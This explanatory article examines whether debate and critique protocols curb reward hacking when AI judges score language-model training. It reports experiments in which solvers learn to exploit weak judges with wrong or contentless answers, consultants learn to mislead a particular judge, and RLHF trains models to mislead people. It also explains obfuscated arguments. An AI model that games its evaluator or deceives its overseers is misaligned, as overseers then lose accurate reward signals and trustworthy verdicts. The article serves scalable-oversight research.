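# Whether debate and critique protocols resist reward hacking in AI training

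## Reward hacking, judges and the training protocols compared

Reward hacking means gaining a higher training score by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the intended task better. An AI model can learn to do this whenever the judge that scores it makes mistakes, as nearly every judge does. Debate and critique protocols try to prevent this by having a second model point out what is wrong with an answer before the judge scores it. This may not work, because the second model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Most experiments that train language models this way and measure reward hacking date from 2025 and 2026.

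### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update rule changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Often only the relative scores matter. For example, group relative policy optimisation, a common update rule described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), makes an answer more probable if it scored higher than the other answers to the same question and less probable if it scored lower.

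Training of this kind commonly maximises an objective of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(q,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where q is a question, y an answer that the model π writes to it, and r the reward. The last term is a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The task enters the formula only through r. If r is 1 for a wrong answer that looks right, the update strengthens whatever produced that answer, just as it would for a right one. The penalty slows good and bad changes alike.

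For some tasks a program can compute r. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check replaces a learned model of human preferences. The model gets a fixed reward if its answer passes and nothing otherwise. The check compares the final answer with the known one in mathematics and runs tests on the code in programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR, but an answer may still pass the check without being right, as when a program satisfies weak tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker as noisy, with separate error rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. So RLVR gives only an approximate upper bound on what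 training with a fallible judge could reach.

Much of what people want from AI systems has no such check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about a Google DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of code. Tests can show that a program works, but not that other programmers could maintain it. Writing quality and open-ended research have no correct answers to check against. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), far more than people could assess at the pace of training. The practical substitute is a judge, meaning the model, program or person whose verdict sets the reward. When the judge is a language model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems to score the training of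 the next generation, in which case the judge will often be weaker than the model it scores.

### When a judge's mistake becomes hacking

A weak judge accepts some wrong answers at the start of training, before the model has learned anything about that judge. Those errors are not reward hacking, so *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures hacking as the rise since step 0 in the share of outputs that are wrong but that the judge accepts.

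A model can hack a reward without intending to. If a judge scores answers higher for a confident tone, training makes such answers more common. The same thing happens with simple rules about layout. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for correct answers in a prescribed format, which a model could earn by giving the answer immediately and skipping the detailed reasoning. When a model exploits the judge's errors, this is called judge hacking.

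Researchers can imitate this pressure without training a model. In best-of-N, they sample N outputs from a fixed model and keep the one the judge scores highest, so a larger N selects more strongly for whatever raises the judge's score. This method takes little compute, but it can select only among outputs the model already produces.

### One solution under four protocols

Suppose we ask a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. It writes that 33 are divisible by 3 and 20 by 5, and answers 53. The right answer is 47, because six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are divisible by both and the sum counts them twice.

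The solver is the model that produces the answer. Its other names in published studies are the proposer, the generator, the clue model and Alice. The critic, named Bob in one study, is a model that argues against the solver's answer, or assesses it, before the judge decides. The four protocols differ as follows in training.

| Protocol | Who speaks | What the judge sees | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
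| Direct judging | The solver | Question and solution | The solver, if the judge accepts |
| Consultancy | One model, in favour of an answer | Question, answer and the case for it | The advocate, if the judge accepts |
| Critique protocol | The solver, then the critic once | Question, solution and critique | The solver if the judge accepts, the critic if it rejects |
| Debate | Two models, in turn | Question and the whole exchange | Whichever model the judge favours, at the other's expense |

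The baseline is direct judging, in which the judge has to notice the double counting without help. The solver's reward is 1 if the judge accepts the answer 53, and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives several verdicts on the same solution, the reward can be r, the share of verdicts in the solver's favour.

Consultancy adds an advocate but no opponent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a model argues for an answer, the judge asks it probing questions, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge decides. An advocate for 53 might correctly list the multiples of 3 and of 5, but would have no reason to bring up 15. The experimenters assigned the advocate the correct or the incorrect answer with equal probability; in a variant, "open consultancy", it chose for itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has the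 solver defend the answer it gave, which is closer to what would happen in training. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. That paper also points out that ordinary chatbot use has this structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, which reports an experiment with a word game, uses "consultancy" in another sense. The model attaches a list of specific claims to its output, and the overseer (another word for the judge) only has to check those claims. For the counting problem, the list might contain "33 multiples of 3" and "20 multiples of 5". Such a list saves the judge work and leaves little room for rhetoric. Both claims are true, but the list omits the numbers that are multiples of both.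 One can therefore infer little about checklists from results on advisers who argue for an answer, or the reverse, even though both are called consultancy.

In a critique protocol, the critic reads the solution and writes one critique. It might say that the solution counts 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 twice, making the total six too high. The judge can then check that one short claim instead of searching the whole solution. If the solver receives a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r, whatever the solver wrote. If the solver had correctly answered 47, the critic would still gain by getting the judge to reject the solution, but it would need a spurious critique, an objection that lowers the judge's opinion of an answer without identifying a real flaw. Critics need not always attack, however. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic records whether it agrees with the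 answer before any speeches are made.

In debate, the solver can reply to the critique, the critic may reply in turn, and the judge reads the whole exchange. A solver that had answered 47 could answer a false objection by listing the six shared multiples, while one that had answered 53 would have to defend it with false claims. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, both players first state an answer (possibly the same one), then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each player maximises its own probability of winning, which makes the game zero-sum. Rewards of r and 1 − r sum to one instead of zero, but they give the players the same incentives. The hope is that a solver facing the strongest available reply does best by giving an answer that holds up against it.

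The terms "debate" and "critique" overlap here as well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) drop the rival answer and have the critic respond only to the solver's. Their shortest form of "debate" is one solution followed by one critique, which is a critique protocol. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* likewise describes its critiques as roughly equivalent to single-turn debate.

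Debate and critique are not needed after training. Irving and colleagues note that the system can stop after stating its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's first response at deployment, and they accept that a critic may lie during training because only the correctness and alignment of that first response matter to them. This is reasonable as long as the critic's lies do not corrupt the verdicts from which the solver learns.

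### Why the experiments use known answers

We can tell whether a model fooled the judge only if we know the right verdict, and nobody reliably knows it on the tasks that motivate this research. The general problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors is called scalable oversight. The standard experimental design for studying it is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a research programme.

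In sandwiching, a model's ability falls between that of experts, who can evaluate the task reliably, and that of well-meaning non-experts, who lack some of the knowledge or skill. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts only score the outcome at the end. Bowman and colleagues borrow Cotra's example, which asks whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) defines the measure as the gap between the alignment achieved by non-expert supervision and that achieved by expert supervision.

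Most experiments simplify this setup. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer key of an existing test, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) also replaced the non-experts with weaker language models. In the word game, both overseers are short programs. The reference program checks everything, while the flawed one skips some of the words or gives them too little weight.

The experimenters have an answer key that gives the correct verdict, or ground truth, but they withhold it from training. They do this to imitate the situation in which no answers exist, while keeping a way to see what went wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this can look artificial, since anyone who had the answers would train on them.

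But these tasks are unlike the ones that matter most. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, and an argument can lead the judge back to it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn that a language-model judge may find it much harder to tell plausible argument from sound reasoning on a question of taste or values. Before anyone generalises from a good score in a sandwiching experiment, *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* asks for an analysis of how the method compensates for the overseer's weakness, and a reason to think that it would do so in the same way on the real task. For tasks with no answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, held out of training, as a proxy for ground truth.

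### Measuring the judge

With ground truth in hand, every verdict falls into one of four classes. A true positive (TP) is a correct solution that the judge accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a correct one that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is a wrong solution that the judge accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a wrong one that it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines the four counts:

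$$\text{Judge MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FP\times FN}{\sqrt{A\times C\times W\times R}}$$

Here A is the number of solutions the judge accepts (TP + FP), R is the number it rejects (FN + TN), C is the number that are correct (TP + FN), and W is the number that are wrong (FP + TN).

The coefficient is 1 when every verdict agrees with the ground truth, 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 when every verdict is wrong.

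An invented example shows why the reward alone can mislead. Both early and late in training, 60 of 100 solutions are correct. Early on, the judge accepts 55 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones. Later it accepts 55 correct and 30 wrong, so the total accepted rises from 65 to 85 although the number of correct solutions hasn't changed.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (TP) | 55 | 55 |
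| Correct, rejected (FN) | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong, accepted (FP) | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong, rejected (TN) | 30 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 65% | 85% |
| Judge MCC | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The early value is (55 × 30 − 10 × 5) / √(65 × 60 × 40 × 35), or 1,600 / 2,337. The late value is (55 × 10 − 30 × 5) / √(85 × 60 × 40 × 15), or 400 / 1,749. The solver solves as many problems as before, but someone who saw only the reward would conclude that it had improved by 20 percentage points.

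MCC also falls when the critic fools the judge. Suppose critiques lead the judge to accept only 25 of the 60 correct solutions, while it still accepts the original 10 wrong ones. Acceptance drops to 35%, which could look like appropriate strictness, but MCC is about 0.17. Kenton and colleagues (2026) chose MCC partly because it falls with hacking in either direction, and their working definition of reward hacking is a decline in judge MCC during training.

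That definition can mislead because MCC depends on the mix of correct and wrong solutions as well as on the judge. If the solver improves until 84 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge keeps its early error rates, the judge accepts 77 of the correct solutions and 4 of the 16 wrong ones. MCC then falls from 0.68 to 0.62, although the solver has not exploited the judge. A small decline is weak evidence of hacking unless the judge's error rates or the solver's true accuracy also get worse.

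The ground truth is also limited because it checks only the final answer. If a solver reaches the correct answer by faulty steps and the judge rejects the solution because the critic exposed the fault, the rejection still counts as a false negative.

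## Training against a judge with no opponent

When a judge reads only the solver's answer, training can raise the judge's approval without making the solver better at the task. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how fast and how far this goes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* examines whether one can predict, before training, which of a judge's flaws a solver will exploit. Neither experiment included a critic, so their results show what a critic would have to prevent.

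### Approval without improvement

Wang trained two solvers from the openly available Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and matched them with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in twelve pairings. The judges had no special training. Each received a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward rose with the probability the judge gave "Yes" relative to "No". Wang left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

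His measure of hacking starts from the judge's false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The fooled fraction h is the rise in that rate as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR₀ is the rate before training. For the smaller solver and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate started at 0.265 and later rose to about 0.86, so h was about 0.8. The results below are for the smaller solver with six of the judges, and with the correct answer as the reward instead of a judge.

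| Source of reward | Correct on new problems, start → step 150 | Accepted by the judge, start → step 150 | h, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
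| Correct answer | 33% → 32% | – | – |

Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points at any stage in any of the twelve pairings. In control runs that used the correct answer as the reward, the larger solver gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve in the judged runs was due to the judges. The smaller solver made no detectable gain even in the control runs, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may only mean that 150 steps were too few. But it didn't get worse in the control runs either, so the training recipe alone cannot explain the falls to 9% and 2%.

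This was easy to miss during training, because the share of correct answers among the solver's training samples rose in eleven of the twelve pairings. Wang compared those samples, which include some randomness, with the answers the solver gives when it always picks the most probable next token. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger solver's random samples were 23 points more accurate, while its most probable answers had barely changed. The solver had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured.

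The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The solver correctly found 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A language model sorted 220 such answers by their first error and found 127 with a wrong plan, 54 with an arithmetic slip and 28 that misread the problem. A critic could expose most such errors in a sentence, and the judge would then need to check only one step.

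### The judge's ability and its lead over the solver

The baseline in Kenton and colleagues' (2026) Google DeepMind experiment is a solver trained alone. They hold that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the solver. If the gap between the two models determines how fast hacking develops, it should develop more slowly when the judge has a larger lead over its solver. Wang tested this with two comparisons that he chose in advance. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller solver, and the 7-billion-parameter judge had 4.9 times as many as the larger solver. But h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge and about 90 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. In the second comparison, h also reached 0.5 sooner with the judge that had the larger lead (19 steps against 37).

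How badly a judge was fooled was more closely related to how well it could tell correct answers from wrong ones before training than to the capability gap. Wang measured this ability by AUC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the twelve pairings, the final level of h had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the capability gap, and the latter could have been zero. Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to show that the two correlations differ. Size was also a poor guide, since the judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters in the table ended with h anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85, depending on the model family.

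These results do not refute the view of Kenton and colleagues (2026), because Wang hardly tested the case they describe. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved the problems about as well (58.5% against the solver's 61%). Both that judge and the one Wang compared it with were fooled almost completely, so the comparison could not show a difference between them. The tests also used only one kind of problem, with two to four runs per pairing, and every judge answered with a single word and no reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang says he checked all the numbers.

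### Predicting the first loophole

The judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* had an easier task, since each could compare the solver's answer with a reference. Some still accepted answers with no content, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The experimenters studied 14 families of such answers. Their idea is that a loophole can spread only if the solver sometimes uses it and the judge sometimes rewards it, so they multiply the two rates to get the loophole's exposure:

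$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times\text{FPR}$$

N is the number of answers per training step (256 here), p is the share of the solver's answers that use the loophole, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. If the solver writes a lone brace in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts 63% of them, as one judge did, the exposure (N × p × FPR) is about 6.5 rewarded braces per step. A string that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of answers has an exposure of about 0.7, so training should reinforce the brace more.

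Only 19 of the 174,760 answers from the untrained solver, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fell into any of the 14 families. The experimenters therefore planted the loopholes by fine-tuning the solver on examples in which strings from these families replaced some of the real answers. They then ran reinforcement learning against seven judges. They counted a loophole as exploited when the share of wrong, accepted answers using it rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next check.

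This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the solver first exploited the loophole with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted the first loophole in 6 of those runs, and the solver's habits alone in only 2. The experimenters recorded predictions before ten more runs, and nine were right. Exposure predicts only the first loophole, though. In several runs, the solver later switched to another loophole that the judge accepted more often.

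Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the solver had originally got right only once or twice in eight attempts. The update rule, which scores answers relative to one another, offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, the rule strengthens each accepted answer in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to the hard problems, which gives a value of about 1.9, and about 65% of answers to the easy ones, which gives 0.7. A hack that earns the only reward in its group therefore changes the solver much more than one rewarded alongside several correct answers. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

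One comparison complicates Wang's finding that better judges are fooled less deeply. A judge fine-tuned for checking mathematics was more accurate than the original model (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. Solvers exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-problem runs and the original in one. A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still have a weakness that solvers learn to exploit during training. The experimenters had planted these strings, so we can't tell how often larger solvers would find them on their own.

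### When the model can argue its case

Consultancy gives a model more opportunity to exploit a judge because the model can argue for its answer as well as state it. The main comparisons of consultancy with debate date from 2024 and used models that newer ones have replaced.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from a reading test called QuALITY. The models arguing could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. A tool checked the quotes against the text. Each question had two possible answers, and the consultant was assigned the wrong one half the time.

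| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, mainly with best-of-N sampling. The judge became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which earlier training had pushed towards honesty, already argued well for correct answers and so had more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones.

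Some of that decline follows from the set-up. Let a be the share of cases in which the judge sides with a consultant who is right, and b the share in which it sides with one who is wrong. If the two cases are equally common, the consultant's win rate w is (a + b)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2. Replacing b with 2w − a gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+a-w\;\le\;\tfrac32-w$$

because a cannot exceed 1. A judge that agrees with the consultant 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, however good the arguments are. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, make a related criticism. They point out that the judge Khan and colleagues used, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In their own tests the same model, before any further training, agreed with the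 consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the cases.

To make the comparison fairer, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human judgments until it no longer favoured the consultant in this way. They then used this judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same reading test, once as a debater and once as a consultant. Given two speeches for the same side, the training made the model more likely to produce the one the judge found more convincing. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

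The consultant seems to have learned to exploit this particular judge. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first, while the trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that had played no part in the training. Win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants, so much of what made the consultants persuasive did not carry over to a new judge.

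Most of the benefit of debate came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, rather than from the models responding to each other. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without seeing the other's speeches. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals affected the verdict, which matters for critique protocols because the critic contributes only objections. An opponent may still be useful during training by making empty assertions less likely to persuade the judge, but they did not train consultants in the side-by-side format, so their experiment cannot isolate that effect.

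### Letting the consultant choose

In consultancy with assigned answers, the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. A capable solver defending its own answers would be wrong less often, so this setup penalises a trusting judge more than real use would. Kenton and colleagues (2024) say it is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks, but did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but on other tasks the benefit was small or absent.

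Open consultancy, which Roger proposed in 2024, addresses the objection by letting the consultant choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues approximated it by keeping only the cases where the model was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. They did the same for debate, with one debater defending its own choice and the other opposing it. Debate was then no longer more accurate overall. Open consultancy did better on the reading tasks and about as well as debate on the rest.

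However, the judges did much worse in open consultancy when the model chose the wrong answer, because they were about as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions. One judge agrees with it every time, while another accepts 68 of the correct answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones. Both judges are right 80% of the time, but the first would reward all 20 errors during training and the second only 8. Open consultancy is the fairer test of whether a protocol gives better verdicts than simply trusting the model. For training, we also need to know how often the judge catches the model's errors.

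Kenton and colleagues did not train any of the models, so they could not show whether the weakness grows when a model learns to exploit it. They tried best-of-N selection in debate, but it made little difference to the judge's accuracy.

### People as judges

People can be fooled in similar ways. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings supply the reward. Arnesen and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that such training can teach models to mislead their evaluators on complex tasks. Wang cites it for the same pattern he found with language-model judges, where answers become more convincing without becoming more correct.

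Human judges may trust a model too much even when nobody has trained it to persuade them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that the model was usually but not always right; it was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online before giving a final estimate.

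After this research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many participants took a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the model's answer, and a non-expert could easily miss such evidence on specialist questions. One participant wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

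Half the participants also received research suggestions from the same model, meant to help them check its answer. The suggestions made no significant difference: accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts reviewed the suggestions for questions the model had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of better criticism.

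Recchia and colleagues also question some encouraging earlier results. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who did not. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model told them. That strategy would beat either party alone without anyone having to detect a mistake by the model. But the pattern does not establish that people used this strategy, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

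In a smaller experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants an argument for each of the two possible answers. Participants who could only talk to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's 75%. Those who also saw the two arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave.

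## Why an opposing critic should help, and what the argument assumes

A critic helps during training if its objections lower the reward for wrong answers more than for correct ones. This is a weaker requirement than making the judge accurate. Theorists have proved that versions of debate meet it under certain assumptions, which always include a judge who gets small enough questions right, at least on average.

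### When honesty pays

Let J(a) be the probability that the judge accepts answer a. In direct judging, training pushes the solver towards the answer with the highest J:

$$\max_a J(a)$$

In a critique protocol, the judge also reads a critique c, so the probability becomes J(a, c). A perfect critic, having read the answer, would choose whichever critique lowers the judge's acceptance most, so the solver does best with the answer that holds up best against its worst critique:

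$$\max_a\,\min_c\,J(a,c)$$

Write V(a) for the inner part, the acceptance probability that answer a keeps after its worst critique. Training favours a correct answer when

$$\max_{a\ \text{correct}}V(a)\;>\;\max_{a\ \text{wrong}}V(a)$$

Take an invented case in which the solver can give either a correct answer or a persuasive wrong one.

| | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Which answer pays |
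|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.70 | 0.85 | Wrong |
| Critic points out real flaws | 0.55 | 0.30 | Correct |
| Judge also believes spurious critiques | 0.20 | 0.15 | Correct |
| Same, but the real flaw impresses the judge less | 0.20 | 0.25 | Wrong |

Without a critic, the wrong answer leads by 0.15. For the correct answer to win, critiques must lower the wrong answer's score by over 0.15 more than they lower the correct answer's. When the critic points out real flaws, the wrong answer loses 0.55 and the correct one loses 0.15, a difference of 0.40. When the judge also believes spurious critiques, the losses are 0.70 and 0.50, and the difference of 0.20 is still enough. In the last row, the losses are 0.60 and 0.50, and the protocol fails because the difference is only 0.10.

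In the third row, the solver still earns more by being right, even though the judge rejects four out of five correct answers and its MCC would be only about 0.07 if half the solutions were correct. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that has tested this max-min game with best-of-N sampling, likewise notes that the solver's accuracy can rise without the judge's rising, provided the verdicts are informative on average. The signal is weak, however. With accept-or-reject verdicts, a gap of 0.05 would need about 460 verdicts on each answer to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 30 for the gap of 0.25 in the second row.

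The condition is also harder to meet than a two-answer example suggests, because it compares the best correct answer with every wrong answer the solver could give. A single wrong answer that keeps a high score after criticism is enough to break the condition if training finds that answer. A real critic may also overlook the flaw in a wrong answer, which leaves that answer's score high, or write a spurious critique of a correct answer, which requires no understanding of the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that model-written critiques sometimes report problems that do not exist. A critic that misses real flaws and readily invents false ones could make training worse than having no critic.

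### Lying and refuting lies

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This has to hold both for wrong answers, which the critic must refute, and for spurious critiques, which the solver must refute. The solver can do so only in debate. Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical and expect that its truth may depend on the setting.

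"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test on images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels that the players revealed in turn. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the second player could change its false digit during the game, accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

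This is good evidence that an opponent can help a judge that sees little, but the liar had few ways to cheat. It could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, so the game had no equivalent of an invented objection. The liar still found the classifier's weak points. Errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly across the digits, whereas the successful lies were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

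"AI Safety via Debate" analyzes how hard a problem a limited judge can supervise. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If such a judge checks one model's answers, it can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions it can verify once it sees them. Each further speech in a debate lets the judge supervise harder problems. If the number of speeches can also grow polynomially, optimal debate solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on running time.

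For example, suppose the solver claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must split its total between the two halves of the range, and it claims 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above 50. The critic finds only 10 above 50 and challenges that count. The solver must then divide its 11 between the numbers from 51 to 75 and those from 76 to 100, and at least one of those counts must also be wrong. After about seven splits, the two disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers needs only about 30 splits.

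The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the theorist can choose a judge who suits the problem and never misjudges the final step. For these reasons, Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. The perfect judge is the most important of these assumptions for reward hacking, because a solver can only hack a judge that makes mistakes. The proof shows that debate can reduce a huge question to a tiny one, so debate should help where judges make fewer exploitable mistakes on tiny questions. People may not make fewer such mistakes if they evaluate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, a bias Irving and colleagues discuss at length. They suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity would limit debate, but they leave open whether people are above it.

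### Flaws that neither side can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power also caused problems in practice. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They found rules that dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later claiming whichever meaning was convenient. One rule, cross-examination, let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued, so the debater had to settle on a meaning early or risk contradicting itself.

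Researchers found no debate rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a debater defends a wrong answer with a long argument that contains a few false steps, and neither side knows which steps are false. The honest debater may know for other reasons that the answer is wrong, but can't point to the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but the dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one, for any X, could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. On the physics questions, though, the obfuscated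 arguments looked much like honest ones.

Their method for making such an argument does not require cryptography. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would support the answer, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false premises to defend the wrong answer easily.

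Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. An honest critic who can't locate the false step can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument of the same length. If the judge accepts this complaint, V falls for correct and wrong answers alike, but if the judge dismisses it, the wrong answer keeps its high score.

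Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to check, or robust enough that overturning it would take many errors. In their complexity-theory analogy, realistic debaters can solve only problems in the class MA, instead of those in PSPACE. For a problem in MA, the debaters can write out the whole proof and a randomised program can check it in polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no such proof, because experts often rely on intuitions from long experience that they cannot turn into steps a layperson could verify.

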